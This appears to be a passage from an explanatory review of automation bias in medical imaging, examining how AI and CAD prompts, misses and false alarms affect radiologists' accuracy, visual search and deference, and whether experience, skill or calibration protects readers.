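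The ImageChecker's prompts carried no such score and had a different effect. In the forms from the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that a false prompt made readers 4.9 percentage points more likely to rate a harmless feature as suspicious. That figure comes from the films of women who had cancer elsewhere in the breast, so it does not show how many healthy women the prompts would cause readers to recall. It does suggest that the readers' good results on false alarms in the 2026 experiment may depend on the scored marks and on the images chosen, since those readers, working alone, had been wrong about most of the healthy women in those images.

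As a group, the readers missed many more cancers with the software on, even though half of them had between seven and 25 years of experience. The experiment had no junior group, so it cannot show whether trainees would have done worse. The readers were also much more familiar with mammograms than with this kind of software, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

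In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser raised a different concern, that clinicians used to software that works well may not notice if an update to it or to the X-ray machine makes the software perform worse. The replies to the 2004 questionnaire support this. In that test, the share of cancers that the software missed more than doubled, and several readers who had used it before did not notice.

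### When the search stops short

If marks draw the eyes, readers may look less at the rest of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tested this on 47 people with no medical training, who searched for a target hidden in visual noise while a camera tracked their eyes. Some had an aid that marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distractors.

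In the first experiment, the aid indicated where a target might be. People who used it did better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people who searched without help. In the second, the aid helped people identify what they were looking at rather than find it. It brought no clear benefit and did not significantly increase the number of unmarked targets they missed. People with the aid looked at a smaller part of the image in both experiments, so searching less of an image does not always mean missing more.

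Radiologists also search less of the breast when they have software. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists with four to 32 years' experience as they read 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With the software on, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5 per cent of the breast, down from 11.1 per cent without it, and the time they spent looking at the tumours rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time barely changed.

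These radiologists became more accurate. The usual summary measure, the *area under the curve*, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. It is the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Average sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. Looking at less of the breast is efficient when the software has marked the right place. Unlike Taib and colleagues, the researchers did not fill the test with the software's mistakes, so we can learn little from the average about what happened when the software was wrong.

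In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Gommers added that software now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do, so wrong output is relatively rare. That is a fair argument about the overall benefit, but the few cancers the software misses will be among the low-scoring cases, and readers who move through those faster will have less chance of catching them.

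Half of the women in this experiment had cancer, compared with about 0.4 per cent in ordinary North American screening. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard and took part in the 2012 experiments, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A radiologist who expects every second case to contain a tumour probably searches unmarked tissue more carefully than one who has not seen a cancer all week. Radiologists who cut their search short could therefore miss a larger share of cancers in a clinic than in the laboratory.

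In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, on the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 *fixations* (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. Yet with the software, readers missed nearly half of the cancers that they would have caught alone. The missing fixation might sometimes have landed on the tumour, but such a small change in search seems unlikely to explain most of these misses.

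The readers' fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which cases this applied to. AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers that the software missed. The researchers' conference abstract reports it for the false alarms, as does Hall, who quotes the researchers discussing it in those terms. It is therefore much more likely that the change applied to the false alarms. If so, the shorter fixations went with better decisions and don't explain why readers missed cancers.

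Other experiments also show no consistent effect on search. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study that compared readers' behaviour at different rates of cancer, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, and the readers missed more cancers. They may have searched less, or they may have dismissed what they saw more quickly. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small experiment with chest X-rays, readers took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the software drew boxes on the image, and they found the abnormalities sooner. Whether marks narrow a search seems to depend on the display and the kind of image.

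### When the reader sees the tumour and dismisses it

A reader can also see a tumour and dismiss it because the machine has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected this in 2004, and some of the best evidence comes from readers' decisions about healthy women. In the British trial, readers could choose a definite "recall", a definite "no recall", or one of two answers in between that called for discussion. When they had hesitated over a healthy woman without the machine, they tended to move closer to a definite "no recall" with it. A reader who hesitates has already found something worrying, so a shorter search is unlikely to explain the change.

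One objection to this evidence is that hesitant answers are the most likely to change on a second reading anyway, and for a healthy woman many of the changes will be in the right direction. A broader comparison partly avoids this problem because it does not select cases by the reader's first answer. Across all the healthy cases that the machine left unmarked, the rate of needless recall was six percentage points lower with the machine than without it. Readers seem to have taken the absence of prompts as a sign of health, which was correct for these women.

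The same habit would cause them to miss cancers. Patient Care Online describes a study by Taplin and colleagues of 341 American screening mammograms. When the software failed to mark a visible lesion, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. Taplin suggested in Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) that they "may have been deferring to CAD" and trusting its interpretation over their own. That is plausible, but the result fits equally well with radiologists cutting their search short, since a lesion can be visible on the film without the radiologist having noticed it.

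The forms from the British trial come closer to separating the two explanations, because readers had marked each feature that caught their attention and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5. Alberdi and colleagues analysed 82 cancerous features in the 45 less obvious cancers. The machine had correctly prompted 48 of these features. The table shows, in percentage points, how readers' responses changed when they used the machine.

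| Cancerous feature | Reader marked it at all | Reader rated it 3 or higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine prompted it correctly | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Machine did not prompt it correctly | −4.7 | −3.7 |

Readers gave fewer of the unprompted features a rating of 1 or 2, with the figure falling from 4.7 to 3.7. This suggests that they were overlooking the features, because if they had noticed them as often as before but become less worried about them, there should have been more of these low ratings. The evidence is not conclusive, since a reader who quickly dismisses a shadow may not record it.

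For the correctly prompted features, by contrast, high ratings rose slightly more than the number of marks did, so readers rated as suspicious a few features that they would otherwise have marked as harmless. These differences are small, but they suggest that readers used the prompts to help decide what a feature was, not only to find it.

Alberdi and colleagues describe something similar in readers who talked through their thoughts as they worked. The readers often tried to work out why the machine had marked a spot. Some explained a mark as overlapping shadows that they could "pick apart" and then dismissed it. Others said they could not see why it was there. People who look for a reason behind each mark may well also look for one when a mark is missing, and the obvious reason is that nothing is wrong.

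Eye-tracking can separate the two mechanisms more directly. Researchers divide missed tumours into *search errors*, in which the reader never looks at the tumour, *recognition errors*, in which the reader looks too briefly to take it in, and *decision errors*, in which the reader looks at it for some time but dismisses it. Search errors should become more common if a machine miss shortens the search, and decision errors should become more common if it leads readers to judge what they have found harmless. In the 2026 experiment, fixations changed only slightly but readers found far fewer cancers, so many of them probably looked at the tumour and did not report it.

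## Years of practice: do senior readers reject more of the machine's mistakes?

Many people would expect senior readers to reject more of the machine's mistakes. A radiologist with 20 years of practice has seen thousands of harmless shadows and knows how healthy tissue can imitate disease, so they should recognise a false mark more easily. They should also be surer of their own judgement and less willing to drop it when the software disagrees. If this is right, a hospital could limit the harm from machine errors by giving the software to its most senior readers.

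Older research on automation is consistent with this. Rosbach and colleagues cite the 1998 theory of *technology dominance*, which holds that people with little experience of a task rely too heavily on a decision aid. They also cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which people tended to follow automation when they trusted it more than themselves.

Confidence alone is a poor safeguard, because a senior reader who ignores the software will reject its correct output along with its mistakes. Seniority helps only if senior readers are better at recognising when the software is wrong.

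### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists BI-RADS categories suggested by a simulated AI, which was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. The radiologists believed the system was real, and they had reason to trust it after seeing ten correct suggestions before the test.

The table below combines the accuracy figures with details of the readers from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

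| Group | Readers | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers rated an average of between two and three of the 12 misleading cases correctly, while very experienced readers averaged between five and six. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) the team had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced readers in particular, but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

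A group of five is small, but its members' scores were fairly close together. Rough 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and spreads, are 34 to 57 per cent for the very experienced readers and 10 to 29 per cent for the inexperienced. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between these two groups, though it could easily explain the five-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups.

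A more serious problem, which the researchers acknowledged, is that the readers were never tested without the machine's suggestions. When the suggestions were right, readers with five months of mammography experience did almost as well as those with more than ten years. The newer readers were almost certainly less skilled, so the correct suggestions probably helped them more. Their lower skill may also explain some of their poor results when the suggestions were wrong.

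If the very experienced readers would have scored 65 per cent on the misleading cases without the machine, they lost 30 per cent of their correct answers to its wrong suggestions. The inexperienced readers would have lost the same share if their unaided score had been 28 per cent, and a larger share if it had been higher. So lack of skill could explain the whole difference between the groups only if their unaided scores were about 37 points apart. That seems a lot, even for people with five months' practice. The inexperienced readers were probably both less skilled and more deferential.

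They also gave their own skill at rating mammograms a median score of two out of ten, and the AI's accuracy a nine. Anyone who believed both scores would have good reason to follow the AI's suggestion in a doubtful case.

A suggested category that is too high resembles a false alarm, and one that is too low resembles a machine miss. When the suggestion was too high, the inexperienced readers followed it most, with an average "degree of bias" of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The paper's abstract gives no such comparison for suggestions that were too low. The accuracy figures pool both directions, so they do not show whether the very experienced readers were also better at resisting suggestions that were too low.

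A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision. A reader who moves from category 5 to category 4 has made an error by this measure, but the woman has a biopsy either way. The very experienced readers miscategorized more than half of the misleading cases, but they probably would have mismanaged fewer.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided readings that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on 20 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain's arteries. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software and once without. In each session they had the software for half of the scans, so practice and memory should have affected both conditions about equally.

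The software had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans, mistaking a looping vessel, a harmless widening at the base of a branch or a small side branch for an aneurysm. None of these errors were invented for the study. Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said whether the patient needed follow-up. Each group's three members together made 30 judgements about the false alarms, and the table shows how many fell into each category.

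| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm", alone | "Certainly no aneurysm", with software | Follow-up recommended, alone | Follow-up recommended, with software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |

Working alone, residents (doctors still in specialist training) were as sure as the neuroradiologists that these arteries were healthy, so a difference in unaided performance cannot explain why the software affected them more. Their excess error rate on follow-up was 40 percentage points, meaning that the software led them to recommend follow-up in a net 12 of the 20 cases that they would otherwise have left alone. This is better evidence for the value of seniority than the mammography experiment, at least for false alarms.

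The groups were tiny, however, and one suggestible resident could account for much of the change. Some ratings only moved from "certainly" to "likely" no aneurysm. If a rating of 3 or 4 counts as a diagnosis, the residents' specificity fell from 81 to 66 per cent, which could be due to chance. All of their extra recommendations were for another MRI scan. They recommended a catheter angiogram, which is invasive and carries some risk, only once in each condition.

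The residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software, while the neuroradiologists went from 94 to 97 per cent. The software had marked the true aneurysms in this test, so following its marks helped the residents find them. Without it, some patients would have been spared a needless scan, but the residents would have missed nearly a third of the aneurysms.

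The neuroradiologists may also feel outside pressure to act on the software's findings. Two radiologists told the researchers that fear of legal trouble would make them feel obliged to follow up on these findings, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues attribute such comments to some of the more experienced readers. Another reader said the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, and expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it.

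Senior readers may therefore recognize a false alarm and still act on it, and the patient then has the same needless scan as if the radiologist had believed the software. Nobody could sue over the decisions in this experiment, so the fall in the neuroradiologists' recommendations from 11 to nine may overstate how well they would do in a clinic.

### Subtler errors, with and without a heatmap

In 2026 Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested errors that were harder to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.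 The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category without telling the readers.

When the suggestion came before the reader's own decision, the least experienced pair followed the altered suggestion in 25 of 60 decisions (41.7 per cent) and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30.0 per cent). Even if all the decisions were independent, a difference of seven or more would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

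In the other half of the cases, readers answered before seeing the suggestion, and the researchers counted how often they then switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The least experienced pair did so in 38.3 per cent of cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3 per cent. These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the reader's first answer was wrong and such a switch was impossible. If the less experienced readers started with more wrong answers, the true difference in deference could be larger than ten points. But with only two readers in each group, the difference could also be due to temperament alone.

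The heatmaps seemed to help much more than experience did. With heatmaps, the share of altered suggestions that the six readers followed fell from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent when the suggestion came first, and from 33.9 to 17.2 per cent when it came second. The two least experienced readers followed 20 per cent with heatmaps, a smaller share than the two most experienced readers followed without them.

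Heatmaps might not do as well in practice, for two reasons. The readings with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already seen every examination twice. The researchers had also altered the category, while the heatmap presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis, so a reader might notice that the two did not match. If the AI had made the mistake itself, its heatmap would probably have matched the wrong category and made it more convincing.

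Other experiments are less encouraging. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system also had a heatmap, visible in RSNA's pictures of the interface, but readers still followed many of its wrong suggestions. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a heatmap before the AI's diagnosis. On abnormal X-rays, the heatmap lowered their average accuracy from about 66 to 58 per cent.

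### Students, residents and pathologists

That radiography experiment compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. Students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 per cent after they saw its wrong output, and radiographers' fell from 68.6 to 64.3 per cent. Correct output raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 points among radiographers.

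If these figures are right, the radiographers benefited from the AI's correct output as much as the students did and lost less from its mistakes, so they were not simply refusing to change their minds. However, the figures for wrong output rest on only 53 final answers from students and 39 from radiographers, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The students did say significantly more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind, in about 33 per cent of responses compared with 19 per cent for the radiographers.

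The qualified radiographers ranged from those in their first year of work to those with more than 20 years of experience, and the researchers did not compare their results by length of service. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effect of qualifying as a radiographer, but not about the effect of further years of practice.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested false reassurance as well as false alarms. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 breast cases that a chatbot had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case described the imaging findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the chance of cancer. For each case, half of the residents saw a sensible estimate and the other half saw one that was at least 33 percentage points too high or too low.

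The ten early-stage residents were in their first three years of training. The ten advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year, and all had completed a period of work in breast imaging. For the cases describing cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 decisions when the estimate was sensible, but in only 12 of 25 when it was falsely low. Advanced residents chose correctly in 22 of 25 decisions with the sensible estimate and 24 of 25 with the falsely low one. On benign cases, a falsely high estimate reduced the early-stage residents' correct decisions from 19 to 12 of 25, while advanced residents made 23 correct decisions with either estimate.

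The gradient is steep in both directions, and false reassurance seems to have harmed the early-stage residents at least as much as false alarms did. But readers always had an estimate, so the drop from 23 to 12 combines the help from a good estimate with the harm from a bad one. The early-stage residents also had trouble with the task itself. Even with a sensible estimate, they put the cancer cases in the right BI-RADS range only 44 per cent of the time.

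The errors were also large enough for a trained person to spot. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. The gap between junior and senior readers was much smaller in Milan, where the errors were subtler. That would make sense if experience mainly helps readers spot implausible output, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

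The pathology experiment has a better spread of senior participants. Of the 28, 15 had more than 15 years' experience and only two had less than five. Rosbach and colleagues scored how much weight each expert gave the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1. For a person of average confidence, their statistical model implies a score of about 0.65 with less than five years' experience and 0.47 with more than 15, so the most senior pathologists still moved nearly halfway to the AI's estimate.

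This score counts movement towards good estimates as well as bad ones. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, so a senior pathologist who moved less may have missed some of the benefit. Rosbach and colleagues do not break down by experience how often a wrong estimate overturned a correct answer. Their result suggests that senior readers defer less, but it does not show that they are better at choosing when to defer.

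### How much weight the claim can bear

Nearly every result favours the more experienced readers, and agreement across such varied methods is some evidence that experience helps. But in the three experiments where radiologists with different levels of experience read images, the most experienced groups had five, three and two members, so the evidence on very experienced radiologists in these comparisons comes from only ten people.

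The machines were also wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues and Pesapane and colleagues each made 30 per cent of the suggestions in their main sets wrong, and half of the brain scans carried a false alarm. Partly for this reason, Sánchez warns against treating the mammography results as an estimate of what would happen in routine screening. The effect on the gap between junior and senior readers is hard to predict. Frequent errors give a knowledgeable reader many chances to notice mistakes and become suspicious of the software. If the software were nearly always right, the same reader would have less reason for suspicion, and the advantage of seniority might shrink.

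Years of practice can also be hard to separate from specialisation. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm experiment had between eight and 18 years in radiology, but they also specialised in the brain and had spent at least three years performing procedures inside arteries. Someone who regularly guides catheters through these vessels should recognise a harmless loop that a general radiologist with 18 years' experience might not.

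Results from the middle groups in two of the experiments fit the idea that practice with the particular kind of image matters more than years since qualifying. The groups were similar in seniority, with the moderately experienced mammogram readers averaging 5.4 years of experience and the middle group for the brain scans having between five and 6.5 years in radiology. Yet the mammogram readers did almost as badly with wrong suggestions as the beginners did, while the brain-scan readers changed their follow-up recommendations very little. One difference is that the mammogram readers had spent about 13 months on that kind of image, compared with two or three years for the brain-scan readers. The tasks and measures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

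### Mistakes that leave nothing to reject

In most of these experiments, the machine's mistake appeared on the screen as a mark, a category or a percentage. The reader could judge whether it made sense, and a senior reader has more knowledge to draw on. When software leaves a tumour unmarked, nothing prompts the reader to question it. The reader has to search the image as if the software were not there, and 20 years of practice may not make people better at that.

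The cases of false reassurance among the Turkish residents come closest to a test, but those residents read a description of a suspicious finding that someone else had already spotted. Their results suggest that more training protects against dismissing a known finding because an AI rates the risk as low. We can't tell from these results whether training also protects against overlooking a tumour in the first place.

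Kim and colleagues did not test machine misses, but their readers' comments about them are worrying. Many assumed that the makers of commercial software had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. The published sensitivity of such systems ranges from 67 to 100 per cent. All three groups also read faster with the software, including the neuroradiologists, who cut their reading time by 23 per cent. The neuroradiologists' resistance to false alarms is not evidence that they still searched the unmarked arteries as carefully as before.

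The best evidence on machine misses, from Taib and colleagues and the 2004 ImageChecker experiment, comes from experienced readers. Their experience did not fully protect them from being misled by the machine's misses. Neither experiment included trainees, who might have missed a smaller or larger share of the cancers they could find without the machine.

Skilled senior readers may even miss more additional cancers because of the software than trainees do. Suppose that, reading alone, a consultant would find 70 of 100 cancers that the software fails to mark and a trainee would find 40. If using the software causes each of them to miss 40 per cent of the cancers they would have found, the consultant misses 28 extra cancers and the trainee 16. The consultant still finds more, 42 compared with 24, which is a good reason for a hospital to prefer the consultant but does not show that the software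 affected the consultant less.

It is therefore a reasonable working assumption that specialists reject more of the software's false alarms than trainees do. There is less reason to assume that readers with 20 years' experience do better than those with ten, since hardly anyone has compared the two. The assumption that senior readers catch more of the cancers the software misses is close to a guess. A hospital that relies on them to do so should test this by having them read scans of known cancers with and without the software.

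## Skill, specialism and familiarity: three other meanings of experience

Researchers often use a radiologist's years of practice as a stand-in for skill, because years are much easier to find out than accuracy. In breast screening, years of practice only partly indicate skill.

RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* describes a study of one year's results from 224 radiologists and 177 radiographers in the NHS programme. AuntMinnie's *Could radiographers help with double reading of mammography?* reports that readers with more than ten years' experience found 7.75 cancers per 1,000 women and those with five years or less found 7.71. But the longer-serving readers recalled 4.8 per cent of women, compared with 5.8 per cent for the newer ones, which spared about ten women in every 1,000 a needless recall.

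The study compared different people rather than the same people over their careers, so it can't show that practice caused the difference. A smaller study by Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023), *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, suggests the opposite about sensitivity. It tested 22 British radiographers on 60 mammograms. Sensitivity varied with years in the role, but also with breast specialism and the number of mammograms each person read per week and per year. With so few people, it is hard to tell which of these mattered, since the busiest readers may also be the specialists with the longest service.

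### The six best readers in the British trial

The British trial of the ImageChecker recorded how well each reader did alone, so its results can be used to examine skill itself. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report that the machine made no significant difference on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity was 76 to 80 per cent both with and without prompts. Radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly either, and the team found no evidence that prompts affected able and less able readers differently.

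They ran a second study designed to favour the machine. It used 44 cancers, each of which a reader had previously missed, and the team preferred cancers that the machine had prompted. Even then, sensitivity rose only from 78 to 81 per cent, just short of statistical significance.

An average effect near zero could still hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo and colleagues looked for this in the 50 readers' decisions from the first study. They scored each reader's *discriminating ability* from the unaided readings:

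discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80 per cent of women with cancer and 15 per cent of healthy women has a specificity of 85 per cent and scores 0.65. A perfect reader scores 1, and one who recalls half of all women at random scores 0, so recalling many women is not enough to earn a high score. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

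The researchers defined the *difficulty* of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the machine. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, because every reader caught them.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates a probability from many yes-or-no outcomes. One regression estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty without prompts, and another estimated this with prompts. The procedure added a term to each equation only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Subtracting the first probability from the second gave the estimated effect of the prompts for each combination of reader ability and cancer difficulty.

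The machine's estimated effect was positive for some combinations of reader ability and case difficulty and negative for others. Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, near where the effect seemed to change, and then examined the actual decisions. With the machine, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

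If this is right, giving CAD to a hospital's best readers may make them worse at detecting the cancers for which the hospital most needs them. But the evidence is limited. Without CAD, the six readers made 89 decisions on the hard cancers, 36 of them recalls. A fall of 14.5 percentage points means about 13 fewer recalls, or roughly two per reader. The other 44 readers gained about 32 recalls, less than one each.

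The researchers also chose both dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay. This makes a striking contrast easier to find, and the confidence intervals aren't adjusted for that choice. Povyakalo and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory.

It is also unclear whether the six readers were accepting the machine's mistakes. The machine had missed 11 of the 15 hard cancers, so accepting its misses would be a natural explanation. But when the researchers split the cancers by whether the machine had prompted them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group. The largest loss their regressions estimated, 43 points for a reader of very high ability, was for cancers that the machine had prompted correctly, so accepting a machine miss could not explain it. That estimate may be mostly noise, though, since only one or two readers scored so high.

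### Skill or a good day

The six readers qualified for the top group by doing well in the unaided session, which was also the baseline for measuring the machine's effect. If some of them did well by chance, they would probably have done worse the next time with or without the machine. This is *reversion to the mean*, the tendency of people selected for an extreme result to be closer to average when measured again.

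Suppose 100 equally skilled readers each have an even chance of catching each of ten hard cancers. Reading unaided, about 17 of them will catch seven or more by luck, with an average of 7.4. If all 100 then read the same cancers with a machine that has no effect, those 17 will catch five on average, so the machine will seem to have made them miss 2.4 more cancers each. The 17 or so who caught three or fewer unaided will seem to have gained as much. A useless machine will therefore appear to help weak readers and harm strong ones, which is the pattern in the British trial.

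*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this illusion can be. It used data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each possible finding, such as a collapsed lung, a radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The error was the difference in points between this number and the average answer of five chest specialists.

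When Yu and colleagues used the same X-rays to measure both skill and benefit, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more from the AI. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra improvement, and the relationship was highly significant. They then used *split sampling*, which measures skill on one set of cases and the machine's effect on another, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

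In the example of the 100 readers, an analyst could rank them on five of the cancers and compare the two sessions on the other five. Readers who had been lucky on the first five would average 2.5 of the other five in both sessions, and the false effect would disappear. Yu and colleagues used a version that wastes less data. For each X-ray, they calculated the radiologist's average unaided error on all the other X-rays and used that average to predict the AI's effect on the one left out. An average from a limited number of cases is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise can make a real relationship look weaker, so they corrected for it.

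Povyakalo and colleagues did not split their sample, but they argued that reversion to the mean was unlikely to have influenced their results much, because the correlation between discriminating ability and unaided sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The argument has some merit. If the six readers scored highly mainly because they recalled few healthy women, luck with the cancers would have had little effect on their selection.

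But with 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that there is no correlation. Sensitivity is also part of discriminating ability, so a lucky recall of a cancer raises both. On the 15 hard cancers, the six readers caught 40 per cent unaided and the other 44 caught 29 per cent. If the whole 11-point advantage was luck, it would vanish on a second reading with a machine that had no effect. Only three or four of the 14.5 points, or about three decisions, would then be due to the machine. Some of the advantage was surely real skill, so this is close to the worst case for the finding.

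Yu's result therefore casts doubt on the size of the effect that Povyakalo and colleagues found, but does not show that it was zero. Taylor's second study might allow a better test if its 35 readers also took part in the first. Researchers could then rank the readers by their unaided results in the first study and measure the machine's effect in the second.

### What predicted benefit among 140 radiologists

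Small studies often report that less senior readers gain more from AI. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories with and without AI. Those with six to ten years' experience improved by about ten points on a 100-point score that gives each category equal weight, while those with more than ten years improved by about four. With so few people at each level, one unusual reader could produce such a gap.

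Yu and colleagues had far more readers. Their 140 radiologists looked for 15 possible findings in X-rays from 324 patients. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without it. The other 33 read each of their 60 cases both with and without AI, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.

The AI's effect varied considerably between radiologists. The average error fell by 0.47 points in the half who did best with it and rose by 0.36 in the other half. For comparison, individual radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For 136 of the radiologists, the researchers tested three possible predictors of the overall effect: having more than six years' experience, specialising in the chest, and having used AI tools before. None of the three predicted it, alone or in combination.

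The combined prediction did no better than chance. Radiologists predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07. But if we treat the two groups as independent, the data are also compatible with a true difference of up to roughly 0.4 points in favour of the second group, about half the gap between the radiologists who did best with AI and the rest. Background might therefore matter moderately, but it doesn't reliably predict who will benefit from AI.

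Unaided skill did not reliably predict the AI's effect either, but it did predict how well a radiologist would perform with the AI. When Yu and colleagues sorted the results into five bands by unaided error, the average error with AI ranged from 8.0 points in the best band to 14.9 in the worst.

The AI's accuracy mattered more than anything about the radiologist. When its estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points, but when it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The AI was that far off in only 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in which it was within 20 points.

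All of the mistakes of more than 80 points were overestimates, so the figure of 16.8 describes the harm from glaring false alarms. Underestimates of up to 60 points were associated with small improvements. Misses may still be harmful, because an AI that gives a 30 per cent chance where specialists give 60 has not missed the finding in the way that software does when it leaves a tumour unmarked. For estimates more than 60 points too low, which are closer to an outright miss, error rose by 3.6 points, but this figure is so uncertain that the true effect could have been an improvement. Yu and colleagues also warn that the AI made its mistakes on particular X-rays, which may have been unusual in other ways.

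### Knowing when to trust yourself

A reader who disagrees with the machine needs some idea of how reliable their own judgement is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using the larger experiment, with 227 radiologists, that supplied Yu's data. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists on two broad chest findings. Giving them its estimates did not improve their average performance, although about 48 per cent of them did better. The estimates helped when radiologists were unsure. They made performance worse when radiologists were confident that a finding was absent, because the radiologists were right often enough in those cases that the AI's advice did more harm than good.

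On average, these radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a harmless shadow looks like disease to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests, and a radiologist who overlooks this will become too confident. Someone can therefore underuse a machine on average and still be misled by it in particular cases.

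Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested whether knowing one's own accuracy helps. Martin called radiologists well *calibrated* if their average confidence was close to their share of correct answers. A radiologist who is 95 per cent sure on average but right 85 per cent of the time is poorly calibrated. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on cases other than the one used to measure improvement.

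Across all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, accuracy rose by an average of 0.52 percentage points with AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less, so a very accurate radiologist with average calibration gained roughly nothing.

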